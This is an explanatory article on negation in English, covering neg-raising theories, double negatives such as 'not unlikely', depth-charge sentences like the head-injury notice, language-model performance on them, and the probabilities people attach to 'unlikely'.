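If "unlikely that p" amounts to "likely that not-p", then "not likely" means the same as "unlikely" when it is neg-raised (read as "likely not"). It may still sound more tentative. Horn observed that negative force weakens as the negation moves further from what it negates, so "I don't think she's happy" is milder than "I think she's unhappy". A reader who infers "She didn't leave" from "It is not likely that she left" goes from "not likely" to "likely not" and then to "not", and neither step is logically guaranteed.

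### The excluded-middle account

In 1973 Renate Bartsch proposed that the step from "not likely" to "likely not" is a short argument with an unspoken premise:

1. It is not likely that she left. (The speaker asserts this.)
2. Either it is likely that she left, or it is likely that she did not. (The hearer assumes this.)
3. Therefore it is likely that she did not leave.

Line 1 rules out the first half of line 2, so the second half must be true. "Not" still applies where the speaker put it. Linguists call line 2 the excluded-middle assumption, but it differs from the logical law of that name, which guarantees only that she either left or didn't. With a threshold of 0.6, line 2 assumes that the probability does not lie between 0.4 and 0.6. With "think", the corresponding assumption is that the person has an opinion. The assumption adds nothing to an affirmative sentence such as "It is likely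 that she left", which already makes line 2 true.

When line 2 is implausible, the stronger reading disappears. In Bartsch's example, Peter has heard of Caesar and Brutus but doesn't know whether they lived at the same time. Peter doesn't think that Brutus murdered Caesar, but no one would conclude that he thinks Brutus didn't murder him.

Bartsch treated the assumption as a general condition on using such predicates. Horn objected that neg-raising depends on the particular word. For example, "want" neg-raises but "desire" doesn't, and German "hoffen" does although its English translation "hope" doesn't. Gajewski therefore makes the assumption part of the meaning of individual predicates. On his account, "x thinks that p" presupposes that x thinks p or thinks not-p. Presuppositions remain under negation, so line 2 is still available when the sentence is negated.

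The best evidence for this version comes from sentences with two neg-raising predicates. "John doesn't think Mary wants him to go" can convey that John thinks Mary wants him not to go, so the negation seems to pass through both verbs. Horn noticed that this doesn't happen when "want" comes before "think". "Mary doesn't want Bill to think she left" doesn't convey that she wants Bill to think she stayed.

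Presupposition can explain the difference. A presupposition inside the complement of "think" or "want" normally becomes a belief of the subject. John therefore believes that Mary has a preference about his going. He also thinks that she doesn't want him to go, so he must think that she wants him not to. In the other sentence, Mary wants Bill not to think that she left, and she believes that he has an opinion about whether she did. But she need not want him to have an opinion, so she need not want him to think that she didn't leave. People don't want everything they expect to accompany what they want, just as a patient may want an operation and expect pain without wanting the pain.

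The main objection is that the supposed presupposition doesn't behave like one outside negation. "If John stopped smoking, Bill will be happy" suggests that John used to smoke. But neither "If Bill thinks that Sue is here, he will come" nor "Does Bill think that Sue is here?" suggests that Bill has an opinion about whether she is here. Gajewski acknowledged this problem and later classed neg-raising predicates with "win", whose presupposition (that the person took part) speakers can easily suspend. Romoli, in *A scalar implicature-based approach to Neg-raising*, replies that suspending such a presupposition requires some sign that the speaker doesn't know whether it holds. With "think" in an if-clause, the presupposition doesn't arise in the first place.

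### Neg-raising as an implicature

Romoli keeps Bartsch's three-line argument but derives line 2 differently. A hearer told "Not every student came" infers that some did. The speaker could have made the stronger statement "No student came" but didn't, so the hearer takes it to be false. Romoli proposes that "John believes that p" similarly competes with "John has an opinion on whether p". Under negation, the competing statement is "John has no opinion on whether p", which is stronger than "John doesn't believe that p". The speaker didn't make it, so the hearer infers that John does have an opinion. Since he doesn't believe p, he must believe not-p.

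Saying "It's not likely that she left" suggests that the question isn't a toss-up, because a speaker who thought neither outcome was likely could have called it one.

This version predicts where the inference is missing. "Perhaps John thinks that Fred left" competes with "Perhaps John has an opinion on whether Fred left", which is weaker, so there is no stronger statement for the hearer to reject. The theory's weakness is that it doesn't explain why "believe" competes with "have an opinion" while "be certain" doesn't compete with "be certain one way or the other". Romoli stipulates the competitor for each predicate and points out that the presuppositional account needs a similar stipulation.

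### Neg-raising as movement

The oldest modern account is syntactic. Charles Fillmore suggested in 1963 that "not" starts in the lower clause, where hearers interpret it, and moves to the main clause, where speakers pronounce it. On this account, "I don't think it will rain" means "I think it won't rain" because the two sentences have the same underlying structure.

The strongest evidence that the negation in "I don't believe" can start in the lower clause comes from word order. English puts the auxiliary before the subject after a negative phrase, as in "At no time did he commit perjury", but not after "at any time". Yet "I don't believe that at any time did he commit perjury" is grammatical. *Disentangling two distinct notions of NEG raising* (Collins and Postal, 2018) proposes that the lower clause begins as "at no time did he commit perjury". The negation then moves to the main clause,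 where it combines with "do" to form "don't", and leaves "at any time" behind. Inference alone doesn't explain why the inversion is possible. However, Horn found similar clauses after "I can't say that", which somewhat weakens the evidence because "say" isn't a neg-raising verb.

But movement can't account for every neg-raised reading. Collins and Postal, who had defended the syntactic account at book length, give several counterexamples. "It is not my opinion that Mars can be colonized" can convey the opinion that Mars can't be colonized, but it doesn't allow strong polarity items or the unusual word order. "Only Carol thinks that it is raining" can convey that everyone else thinks it isn't, although the sentence contains no "not" that could have moved. Collins and Postal conclude that English has both movement and excluded-middle inferences.

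Factive verbs raise another problem. "Fred doesn't like that Marie got the job" suggests that he dislikes it. Romoli and Mandelkern point out that if "not" had moved out of the lower clause, the sentence should mean "Fred likes that Marie didn't get the job", which presupposes that she didn't get it. The excluded-middle account also needs a repair, since "Fred likes that she got it or likes that she didn't" presupposes both outcomes. Replacing that sentence with "Fred likes or dislikes that she got it" solves the problem.

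Some form of inference therefore seems necessary to explain what negated neg-raisers mean, whether or not their grammar also involves movement. Inferential accounts are also more useful for working out what a speaker meant by "not likely", because they identify an assumption that the context may contradict.

### Why "possible" and "certain" do not neg-raise

Horn noticed that neg-raising predicates come from the middle of their scales. "Likely" neg-raises, but the weaker "possible" and the stronger "certain" don't. The table uses Lassiter's probability scale, with a threshold of 0.6 for "likely", to show what would happen if "possible" and "certain" did.

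| Predicate | "It is not … that p" | "It is … that not-p" |
|---|---|---|
| possible | Pr(p) is 0 | Pr(p) is below 1 |
| likely | Pr(p) is 0.6 or less | Pr(p) is below 0.4 |
| certain | Pr(p) is below 1 | Pr(p) is 0 |

If a hearer took "not possible" to mean "possible that not", the strongest denial available would become almost the weakest. Taking "not certain" to mean "certain that not" would turn a mild reservation into a flat denial. Taking "not likely" to mean "likely that not" makes the claim only somewhat stronger, so a misunderstanding matters little. According to Horn, hearers avoid the stronger reading when confusing the two would mislead them too badly.

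The excluded-middle assumption leads to the same division. For "possible", the assumption is that either p or not-p is possible, which is trivially true and can't strengthen anything. For "certain", it is that either p or not-p is certain, which is usually what a speaker who says "not certain" wants to deny. For "likely", it excludes only probabilities near one half, so the hearer has to assume fairly little.

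"Desire" and "hope" are in the middle of the scale but don't neg-raise, so a mid-scale position isn't sufficient. Horn compares neg-raising with indirect requests. "Can you pass the salt?" works as a request much more easily than "Do you have the ability to pass the salt?", although both ask about the same ability. In his view, hearers could in principle apply the same reasoning to any suitable expression, but it has become a convention only for some. This is plausible, but it means that a predicate's position on the scale can't predict which mid-scale predicates will neg-raise.

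### What "doubt" means

To doubt something, a person has to have considered it and found it improbable. So of the two possible readings of "doubt", "not believe" and "believe not", the first is too weak. Someone who has never heard of the Zogloxians doesn't believe that they fought for women's rights, but doesn't doubt it either.

"Believe not" is closer, and Gajewski used it in his later work, treating "doubt" as the opposite of "believe". It may be slightly too strong, since "I doubt that she left, but I wouldn't go so far as to say I believe she didn't" sounds coherent. A natural alternative is to model "doubt" on "unlikely", so that "Peter doubts that p" is true when p has a low probability given what Peter believes. Doubting p then excludes believing p, and whether it amounts to believing that p is false depends on how confident a person must be to count as believing something.

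Judgement data only partly settle the question. Kane, Gantt and White (2021), in *Intensional Gaps*, asked participants how likely it was that "A believed that C happened", given sentences such as "A doubted that C happened". The ratings were low, but high when "doubted" was negated. Kane and colleagues describe this as an inference to a negative belief. But a low rating is correct both when A believes that C didn't happen and when A is undecided, so the ratings can't distinguish disbelief from a lack of belief. It would have helped to also ask whether A believed that C didn't happen.

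"Doubt" can also take a "whether" clause, which has the form of a question and treats p and not-p equally. At least for some speakers, "I doubt whether she left" is therefore more open than "I doubt that she left" and can express hesitation more than a definite leaning. It still differs from "I am unsure whether she left", because being unsure whether she left is the same as being unsure whether she stayed, while "I doubt whether she left" and "I doubt whether she stayed" lean in opposite directions.

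"Believe" is not supposed to take embedded questions, and several linguists have claimed that neg-raising verbs in general do not. *Automatic Extraction of Clausal Embedding Based on Large-Scale English Text Data* (2025) searched for counterexamples and found an embedded question in 19,787 of 497,684 occurrences of "believe", about 4 percent. These counts come from an automatic parser that makes errors, so they are better evidence that exceptions exist than of how common they are.

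### Large-scale judgements

Much of the theory of neg-raising rests on linguists' intuitions about a few dozen predicates. Aaron Steven White and his colleagues at the University of Rochester have tested it on most of the English verbs that take a clause. For *The lexical and grammatical sources of neg-raising inferences*, An and White (2019) collected MegaNegRaising, a dataset covering 925 verbs. Participants imagined a speaker saying "I don't think that a particular thing happened" and rated on a slider from 0 to 1 how likely the speaker was to mean "I think that that thing didn't happen". The sentences deliberately left out specific content so that participants' knowledge of the world couldn't influence their answers.

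An and White varied the verb, the type of complement, the tense and whether the subject was "I" or a third person, which gave 7,936 sentences. They gathered ten neg-raising ratings for each sentence from a pool of 1,108 participants. Participants also rated how easily they could imagine someone saying each sentence, and An and White gave less weight to the neg-raising ratings of sentences that were hard to imagine anyone saying. The results agreed with the literature on the standard cases. "Think" and "believe" scored high with that-clauses, as did "want" and "expect" with infinitives, while "know" and "say" scored low.

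An and White then asked whether neg-raising comes from the verb or from the structure of its complement. Some examples suggest the structure matters. "Jo wasn't known to be very intelligent" can suggest that people knew her not to be, while "Jo didn't know to get groceries" doesn't suggest that she knew not to get any. They fitted statistical models with different numbers of hidden properties for verbs and for structures. Three models tied for the best predictions on data held back from fitting: one with a single verb property, one with a single structural property, and one with both. They preferred the model with both because it fitted the whole dataset best, and concluded that structure matters. The better fit is weak evidence for this because, as they note, adding a property can never make the fit worse, so the ratings are stronger evidence of which verbs neg-raise than of why they do.

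Context also affects the reading. "I don't know that Jo left" can suggest that the speaker thinks Jo stayed, but "I didn't know that Jo left" cannot. *Towards More Robust Natural Language Understanding* (2021) examined 85 test items with "I don't know", "I don't believe" or "I don't think". Annotators read 41 as neg-raised, took five to imply that the complement was true, and disagreed about the other 39.

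An earlier dataset, MegaVeridicality by White and Kyle Rawlins, records what each verb implies about the truth of its complement. Participants read a sentence such as "Someone knew that a particular thing happened", or the same sentence with "didn't know", and were asked whether the thing happened. They answered "yes", "no" or "maybe or maybe not". A verb that gets "yes" in both versions behaves as factive. Kane and colleagues combined these judgements on 517 verbs with MegaNegRaising and new ratings of what the subject believes and wants, for 725 predicates.

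They sorted the predicates into groups with similar patterns of inference. To choose the number of groups, they tested how well each grouping predicted ratings of how acceptable a predicate is in different sentence structures, and took the smallest number that no larger one reliably beat. This gave 15 groups, which accounted for about a third of the variation in the ratings. Neg-raising appeared in only one group, which contains "think", "believe" and "suspect". Factivity was mostly confined to groups of emotional predicates such as "pleased" and "disgusted", though "know" came close in a group of mostly verbs of speaking. "Doubt" went into a group for surprise and disbelief, alongside "surprised" and "stunned".

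No group was both factive and neg-raising, but this may follow from the definitions. Gantt, Hu and Kane, in *Veridicality, Negation-Raising, and Fine-Grained Inference*, point out that the two properties conflict. If a verb is factive, "Jo didn't V that Bo left" implies that Bo left. If it also neg-raises, the same sentence implies "Jo V'd that Bo didn't leave", and because the verb is factive, this implies that Bo didn't leave. "Like" avoids the contradiction only because "Jo didn't like that Bo left" is strengthened to "Jo disliked that Bo left" and not to "Jo liked that Bo didn't leave". MegaNegRaising tests for the second paraphrase, so it can't detect the kind of neg-raising that Romoli and Mandelkern describe.

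The groups also depend on the choice of complement. Kane and colleagues used only that-clauses, which excludes "want" in its usual form, and they expect adding infinitives might reveal a second neg-raising group among verbs of preference. All three datasets consist of verbs and participles, so they contain no judgements about the adjectives "likely", "probable" and "unlikely" and do not directly support Horn's classification of "likely" as a neg-raiser.

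## Sentences with two negatives, such as not unlikely

The two negatives in "It is not unlikely that she left" cancel, as two minus signs do in arithmetic, only if "unlikely" means exactly "not likely". If "unlikely" is only a contrary of "likely", an event can be neither, and "not unlikely" covers this middle region as well as everything likely. For example, if "likely" means a chance above 50 percent and "unlikely" means a chance below 30 percent, Ann's 40 percent chance in the election makes her not unlikely to win, although she isn't likely to.

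The two negatives in "not impossible" do cancel, so "It is not impossible that she left" is true in exactly the same situations as "It is possible that she left". If the longer sentence sounds more grudging, that tone must come from the speaker's choice of words.

### Why speakers use the longer form

George Orwell thought that writers used "not un-" to make banal statements look profound. His cure was to memorise a sentence that begins "A not unblack dog was chasing a not unsmall rabbit", which sounds absurd because English has no adjectives "unblack" or "unsmall". The grammarian Otto Jespersen held that "not un-" is always weaker than the plain adjective, so "this is not unknown to me" means that the speaker is to some extent aware of it. Tessler and Franke (2020) quote both men in *Not unreasonable* and test who was right.

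Laurence Horn's explanation starts from the gap between the contraries "likely" and "unlikely". A speaker who thought that she had probably left could have said "likely", which is shorter and stronger. Choosing "not unlikely" suggests that the speaker had a reason to avoid "likely", most obviously that the probability falls in the gap. Horn treats this as part of a wider division of labour, in which short expressions describe ordinary situations and longer ones describe unusual ones. "She stopped the car" suggests that she used the brake, while "She got the car to stop" suggests that she did something else.

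Manfred Krifka argues that "happy" and "unhappy" are literally contradictories, so everyone is one or the other, but nobody knows exactly where the boundary lies. Speakers therefore use the short words for clear cases and the longer "not happy" and "not unhappy" for people near the boundary. The gap between "happy" and "unhappy" comes from this usage and isn't part of what the words mean. He cites a speaker who recalls, "I don't even think I was unhappy, just not happy".

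Both accounts put the four expressions in the same order, which for probability would be "unlikely", "not likely", "not unlikely", "likely", but they differ on which sentences are literally true. If Krifka's account extends to "likely" and the single threshold is 0.5, "Ann is not unlikely to win" is false, however natural it sounds, whereas on Horn's account it is true.

### Tessler and Franke's model

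Tessler and Franke propose that "not" and "un-" can each form either a contradictory or a contrary, and that hearers work out which one the speaker meant. In their model, a hearer reasons about a speaker, who in turn reasons about a simpler hearer. A version of the model in *Not Unreasonable*, formalised on a five-point scale, has three steps. Here x is a person's degree of happiness, m is the speaker's message, N is a choice of meanings for the negatives, t and u are thresholds on happiness, and ∝ means "is proportional to".

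- **Literal hearer:** L0(x | m, t, u, N) ∝ 1 if m is true of x, and 0 otherwise.
- **Speaker:** S1(m | x, t, u, N) ∝ L0(x | m, t, u, N)^α × exp(−C(m)).
- **Actual hearer:** L1(x, t, u, N | m) ∝ S1(m | x, t, u, N) × P(x) × P(t) × P(u) × P(N).

The literal hearer rules out the degrees of happiness that don't fit the message and treats the rest as equally probable. The speaker prefers messages that point this hearer to the right degree, but also prefers messages that take less effort, measured by C(m). α controls how much the speaker cares about being informative. The actual hearer then infers which combination of happiness, thresholds and meanings would best explain the speaker's choice.

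Suppose that happiness runs from 1 to 5 and that "happy" covers 4 and 5. "Not" always forms a contradictory, so "not happy" covers 1 to 3. "Un-" is equally likely to form a contradictory or a contrary. "Unhappy" covers 1 to 3 if it is a contradictory and only 1 and 2 if it is a contrary. The speaker chooses among the messages "happy", "unhappy", "not happy" and "not unhappy". Let α be 1, and let each "not" halve a message's weight.

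| Degree of happiness | Chance that the speaker says "not unhappy" if "un-" is contradictory | The same if "un-" is contrary | Hearer's estimate after "not unhappy" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 3 | 0 | 1/2 | 30% |
| 4 | 1/3 | 1/4 | 35% |
| 5 | 1/3 | 1/4 | 35% |

Degree 3 accounts for most of the effect. If "un-" is contrary, someone at 3 is neither happy nor unhappy, so the speaker can choose only between "not happy" and "not unhappy", which are equally good. Someone at 4 or 5 is happy, and the speaker usually chooses the shorter word. The entries in the two middle columns add up to 5/3, and degree 3 contributes 1/2, which is 30 percent of the total. After plain "happy", its share would be zero. The hearer also becomes more confident that "un-" is contrary, moving from 50 to 60 percent. A larger penalty for "not" strengthens the effect. If each "not" cuts a message's weight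 to a quarter, the share of degree 3 rises to 42 percent, because the speaker has even less reason to say "not unhappy" about a happy person.

In the full model, the thresholds are uncertain and "not" is ambiguous too. The model predicts that people will interpret "unhappy" and "not happy" the same way when they hear only one of them, since either could be a contradictory or a contrary. When people hear both in the same context, they should interpret them differently, because a speaker who uses two forms probably means two things.

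Tessler and Franke recruited 995 people for three experiments. Participants read a friend's description of someone, such as "William is not unhappy", and placed that person on a slider between the most unhappy and the most happy person. In the first experiment, they rated people described as "not unhappy" as less happy than those described as "happy", as Jespersen would have expected. "Unhappy" and "not happy" received the same ratings, but people described as "short" were rated as shorter than those described as "not tall".

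The second experiment used 20 adjectives that each have two opposites, such as "happy" with "unhappy" and "sad". Some participants rated one description at a time, and the others rated four people side by side. The results supported the main prediction. Participants who saw one description at a time showed no detectable difference between their ratings of "unhappy" and "not happy". Those who compared people side by side rated "unhappy" clearly lower, with a standardised effect of 0.65, where 0.2 counts as small.

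A third experiment added "not not happy", which participants rated near the midpoint of the scale on average. When they saw it alongside "not unhappy", 27 percent of its ratings were on the negative side, compared with 14 percent for "not unhappy". People evidently look for a purpose in the repetition but disagree about what it is. All the adjectives described people, so applying the results to "not unlikely" is an extrapolation, though a fairly natural one.

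### Negative strengthening and politeness

A rival explanation for the matching ratings is negative strengthening, in which hearers take a negated expression to mean more than its literal denial. *Linking language model predictions to human behaviour on scalar implicatures* (Zinova, Arps and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "The room is not large", which suggests that the room is rather small. If hearers strengthen "not happy" in the same way, they take it to mean "unhappy" even though "not" is unambiguous.

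The usual explanation is politeness. "Your essay is not good" is gentler than "Your essay is bad", and a hearer who knows that people soften criticism will infer that the speaker means "bad". This explanation predicts that hearers will take "not good" to mean "bad" more readily than they take "not bad" to mean "good", since praise rarely needs softening.

Politeness can also affect how people interpret double negatives. In the first experiment, a minority of ratings for phrases like "not dishonest" fell slightly on the negative side, as if the speaker had meant "not honest". Tessler and Franke suggest that these participants thought the speaker was trying to spare someone's feelings. "Not unlikely" could work the same way when the event is unwelcome. A doctor who tells a patient that the illness is "not unlikely" to return may think it probably will.

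Strengthening and neg-raising could each explain why "not likely" is understood as "likely not". Comparing good and bad news could help distinguish the two explanations. Politeness is a reason to strengthen "It is not likely that you will recover" but not "It is not likely that the illness will return", while neg-raising should apply to both.

In Tessler and Franke's second experiment, seeing "not happy" and "unhappy" together made people interpret both more negatively, and the shift for "unhappy" was about three times as large. This counts somewhat against strengthening. If "not happy" had taken on the meaning of "unhappy", seeing the two together should have moved "not happy" back towards the middle. The larger shift for "unhappy" suggests that, on its own, it had been vaguer than "not happy". But nobody had stated the strengthening account precisely enough to test it fairly. When Tessler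 and Franke added a neutral alternative such as "fine" to the standard analysis, it predicted that "not happy" could describe extremely happy people.

### Harder combinations

In "not unlikely", the two negatives are next to each other. Negatives are harder to count when one is inside a verb or in another clause. The table again uses the thresholds of 0.5 and 0.3.

| Sentence | Literal meaning | Usual reading |
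|---|---|---|
| It is not unlikely that she left | The probability that she left is at least 0.3 | There is a fair chance that she left |
| I don't doubt that she left | I don't consider it improbable that she left | I am sure she left |
| It is unlikely that he won't come | The probability that he will come is above 0.7 | He will probably come |
| There is no doubt but that she left | There is no doubt that she did not leave | She certainly left |

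Taken literally, "I don't doubt that she left" is true even if the speaker has no idea whether she left. In practice, speakers usually use it to concede that she did, as in "I don't doubt that she left, but I want to know when". This use fits the high belief ratings that Kane, Gantt and White found for negated "doubt".

If "unlikely" means a probability below 0.3, then "It is unlikely that he won't come" puts the probability that he comes above 0.7, which is more than "likely" requires. "It is not unlikely that he will come" has the same two negatives in the other order, but it only puts that probability at 0.3 or higher. A reader who misses either negative in the first example will expect him to stay away.

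"There is no doubt but that she left" contains an extra negative, "but". The word can mean "that not", as in "It never rains but it pours", which means that it never rains without pouring. With that meaning, the sentence would mean that she definitely did not leave. Nobody reads it that way, because "no doubt but that" has become a fixed phrase in which "but" adds no meaning.

Other cases of overnegation, where a sentence has more negatives than the speaker's meaning calls for, are mistakes. In *No head injury is too trivial to ignore*, von Fintel discusses a businessman who, comparing producers in North America, dared others to "refute that the company is not the most efficient". Refuting that would mean showing that the company is the most efficient, so he was in effect insisting that it isn't. Von Fintel thinks the businessman got confused.

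Readers sometimes disagree about what a sentence means. Commenters on *No depth-charge channel is too noisy to be confused by* (2023), a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, argued over "You will never cease to be anything less than impressive to me". "Less than impressive" is negative, "cease" reverses it and "never" reverses it back, so the sentence is an insult. One commenter took it as a compliment, and another defended that reading before changing his mind.

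### No head injury is too trivial to be ignored

The best-known overnegated sentence, supposedly found on the wall of a London hospital, is "No head injury is too trivial to be ignored". Nearly everyone takes it to mean that one should treat all head injuries, however trivial. Wason and Reich (1979), in *A verbal illusion*, pointed out that it means the opposite. Compare "No missile is too small to be banned":

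1. A missile that is too small to be banned is so small that it escapes the ban.
2. No missile is that small, so the ban covers them all.
3. Likewise, a head injury that is too trivial to be ignored is so trivial that it escapes being ignored.
4. No head injury is that trivial, so people can ignore them all.

Line 3 is already absurd, because triviality is normally a reason for ignoring something. The hospital presumably meant "No head injury is too trivial to be treated". Later researchers called such examples depth-charge sentences, perhaps because readers notice the problem after a delay, just as a depth charge explodes some time after it is dropped.

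Language Log's *No wug is too dax to be zonged* reproduces the main experiment. Each of 64 participants paraphrased two sentences after being told to ignore their own views. One sentence made sense when taken literally, like the missile example, and the other conflicted with common sense, like "No error is too gross to be overlooked". Participants got 20 percent of the sensible sentences wrong and 58 percent of the others. Error rates varied a great deal between individual sentences. Only three of 16 people paraphrased the sentence about errors correctly, but 11 of 16 correctly paraphrased "No book is too interesting to be put down". According to the post, parents do tell children to put their books down, so that sentence may not conflict with common sense.

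A commenter on the same post raised a more basic objection. Wason and Reich took the sentence to mean, literally, that all head injuries should be ignored. The commenter's point was that it says only that no injury is so trivial that one must not ignore it, which allows people to ignore injuries but doesn't require them to. The objection seems right, but it doesn't make the usual reading literally correct.

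### Miscalculation or repair

Wason and Reich blamed an overload of negatives. Besides "no", the sentence has "too" (which implies that something doesn't happen), "trivial" (not serious) and "ignore" (not treat). They suspected that "ignore" was one negative too many. Paape and Vasishth (2018), in *A verbal illusion without the verb*, mention some eye-tracking evidence suggesting that the verb was the problem. But Paape, Vasishth and von der Malsburg (2020), in *Quadruplex Negatio Invertit?*, later found that readers have trouble before they reach the verb. When people completed "No head injury is too trivial to", they typically supplied a negative verb such as "ignore" themselves. Readers with better working memory slowed down at the difficult words but were no less likely to misread the sentence.

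Zhang, Ryskin and Gibson (2023), in *A noisy-channel approach to depth-charge illusions*, argue instead that readers repair the sentence. People make slips when they speak and write, so a sensible reader weighs how plausible each intended sentence is against how easily it could have turned into the one on the page:

P(intended | perceived) ∝ P(intended) × P(perceived | intended)

Zhang and colleagues propose that the writer of "No head injury is too trivial to be ignored" intended "No head injury is so trivial as to be ignored", but replaced "so … as to" with "too … to". If a hospital is 1,000 times as likely to want people to treat head injuries as to ignore them, and one writer in 50 makes this mistake, then the sentence is about 20 times as likely to mean that head injuries should be treated as that they should be ignored.

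In their first experiment, 58 participants rated from 1 to 7 how much sense such sentences made. The table gives the average ratings over 32 sets of sentences, with the head-injury set as the example.

| Sentence | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Some head injuries are too severe to be ignored | 5.70 |
| No head injury is too trivial to be ignored | 4.54 |
| No head injury is too severe to be ignored | 4.09 |
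| Some head injuries are too trivial to be ignored | 3.17 |

Only the top sentence makes sense literally, yet participants preferred the depth-charge sentence to the other two. Another group rated how much they agreed with the presumed message, such as "Head injuries should be treated, no matter how trivial they are". The more people agreed with the message, the more sense the matching depth-charge sentence seemed to make.

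That result fits almost any theory, because a reader who gives up halfway through the calculation will also fall back on what is plausible. The last two experiments give more specific evidence for repair. Participants thought a speaker was more likely to say "too … to" when they meant "so … as to" than the reverse. And, as the theory predicts, participants interpreted implausible sentences non-literally more often when the sentences used "too … to" than when they used "so … as to".

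Fang (2023), in *Alternative theories to (and evidence for) Gibson et al. (2013)'s Noisy-Channel Inference*, rejects the noisy-channel explanation. The participants read clean text outside any conversation, so they had no obvious reason to suspect a slip. Fang considers the illusion a failure in something more like perception. Many readers react as if to an optical illusion. Wason and Reich reported that people often adamantly rejected the correct interpretation, and one Language Log commenter couldn't find the literal reading even after reading an explanation of it. Someone who had knowingly corrected a slip should be able to find the literal reading. The correction could be unconscious, but then it would be hard to distinguish from a miscalculation that happens to favour plausible results.

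A few linguists deny there is any mistake, because "too … to" may have a second meaning after "no". Zhang and colleagues reply that there is no evidence for this meaning outside such sentences.

In a pilot study, Wason and Reich asked ten people what followed from "No wug is too dax to be zonged", and four concluded that one should not zong wugs. Readers can't use plausibility to repair a sentence made of invented words, so those four probably miscounted the negatives. Ten people are too few to settle much, but it seems likely that miscalculation and repair both occur, and that the words "head injury" and "ignore" prompt both at once.

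### Language models on overnegated sentences

Early tests of language models found neither human-like errors nor reliable literal reading. *Can Language Models Be Tricked by Language Illusions?* (Zhang, Gibson and Davis, 2023) measured how predictable 32 depth-charge sentences and matched controls were to BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and GPT-3. "No head injury is too trivial to be ignored" should be more predictable than "Some head injury is too trivial to be ignored" to a model that shares the illusion, but not to one that reads literally. Across the three illusions tested, no model behaved consistently like people, and the models resembled people less on depth-charge sentences than on an illusion about grammar.

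That spring a Language Log reader also gave ChatGPT a sentence in which the linguist Neal Goldfarb had stacked as many negatives as he could. ChatGPT replied that its writer recognised the importance of the research. This was a fair guess at Goldfarb's attitude, but he had written the sentence without any meaning in mind and couldn't say what it literally meant.

*Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant, 2025) used direct questions instead. It gave 31 models and a group of native speakers 40 depth-charge sentences, each with a question such as "Can you ignore head injuries?", and counted the literal answer, "yes", as correct. People saw each sentence one word at a time, at two words a second, and had five seconds to answer. The control sentences had fewer negatives, as in "Every head injury is severe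 enough to be ignored".

| Reader | Literal answers, depth-charge sentences | Literal answers, control sentences |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32% | 78% |
| GPT-4.1 | 63% | 99% |
| o3 | 64% | 100% |
| GPT-5 | 83% | 94% |

People gave the literal answer to 28 percent of the depth-charge sentences, so GPT-4o was about as likely to misread them as people were. GPT-5 read most of them literally. Extra reasoning wasn't the cause, since raising GPT-5's reasoning effort from low to high lowered its score by one point. The same change raised o3's score by eight points.

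Small models' scores are harder to interpret. Llama's one-billion-parameter model gave 80 percent literal answers, while the 90-billion version gave 43 percent. But the small model scored only 74 percent on the controls, so its literal answers probably reflect a tendency to say "yes". A literal answer is also weaker evidence of correct parsing for "No dream is too ambitious to be dropped" than for the sentence about head injuries, because the dream sentence is tolerable advice when read literally.

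The literal answer may also not be the best one. A person who asks a model about a hospital notice wants to know what the hospital meant, and "yes, you can ignore head injuries" would be a dangerous reply. The literal reading matters more for a contract or a logic exercise. Amouyal and colleagues tested only how closely a model follows the words, and their questions did not let it report that the words conflict with the likely intention.

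Zinova and colleagues tested a simpler case, the single "not" in prompts such as "This student is intelligent. Put differently, this student is not". A sensible continuation would be a stronger word, such as "brilliant". OPT-125m, a very small model from 2022, ranked the original adjective first in 30 percent of 1,276 prompts, contradicting the previous sentence. In a follow-up with sentences from a large text collection, the negation lowered the score of the repeated adjective in almost every case, but the stronger adjective overtook it in only about a third. At least in a model of this size, then, a negation can affect the scores without changing them enough to produce a sensible continuation.

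## The numbers people and models attach to unlikely

When researchers ask people to put a number on "unlikely", the average answer is usually about 20 percent. Language models give similar numbers. But the word conveys more than a number. People give "unlikely" and "a small possibility" about the same probability, yet "unlikely" makes them think of reasons the event won't happen, while "a small possibility" makes them think of reasons it might.

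### Average answers

*Quantifying Probabilistic Expressions* (Mosteller and Youtz, 1990) combined 20 studies of 52 expressions. The participants were mainly students, physicians, other medical workers and science writers. For most expressions, the averages differed only modestly between studies. "Possible" was an exception because it meant distinctly different things to different people.

Mosteller and Youtz also found that "very" and negation (by "not", "un-", "im-" or "in-") each roughly halve the distance to the relevant end of the scale. If "likely" means 70 percent, which is 30 points from the top, then "very likely" is 15 points from the top, at 85 percent, and "unlikely" is 15 points from the bottom, at 15 percent. "Very unlikely" halves the distance again, to 7.5 percent.

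By this rule, "unlikely" is 35 points from the middle of the scale and "likely" only 20. Other studies found a similar asymmetry. In *Empirical Scaling of Common Verbal Phrases Associated with Numerical Probabilities* (Lichtenstein and Newman, 1967), 188 participants put "quite likely" at 79 percent and "quite unlikely" at 11, although symmetry would put it at 21. Reagan, Mosteller and Youtz found in *Quantitative Meanings of Verbal Probability Expressions* that positive expressions were closer to 50 percent than the matching negative ones, except for expressions with the word "chance".

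If "unlikely that p" simply meant "likely that not-p", we would expect the two averages to be equally far from 50%. They aren't, which is some evidence against that definition but doesn't refute it. The averages describe typical cases, while a threshold describes the limit of a word's use. Two words could have thresholds equally far from 50% even if the typical cases they bring to mind are not.

More recent answers are similar. Thimons (2026), in *Tidy Tuesday*, analysed 5,174 responses to an online quiz that Kucharski describes in *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this*. The average answer was 19 percent for "unlikely" and 72.6 percent for "likely". Four in five answers for "unlikely" were between 5 and 30 percent. The participants chose to take the quiz, and many were highly educated, so they may have more settled views about probability words than most people.

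### Official scales

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, defines "unlikely" as a probability of 0 to 33 percent. The European Food Safety Authority uses 10 to 33 percent, and NATO uses 10 to 40 percent (Teigen, 2022, *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*).

The IPCC's "unlikely" includes the 0 to 10 percent range that it also calls "very unlikely", so an event with a 5 percent chance is both. This matches the threshold analysis, on which "unlikely" only sets an upper limit. NATO's "unlikely" starts at 10 percent because NATO has a separate term, "highly unlikely", for anything below that. This is closer to what hearers normally infer, since a speaker who thought the chance was 5 percent would probably have used the stronger phrase.

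Readers don't reliably follow such definitions. In *Verbal probabilities*, Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) gave 924 people eight sentences from US intelligence reports, each containing "very unlikely", "unlikely", "likely" or "very likely". Participants gave lowest, best and highest estimates of the probability the writers had in mind. One group saw only the sentences. The other groups could also see the official numbers, through a link, in a box that appeared under the mouse pointer, or in brackets after the phrase.

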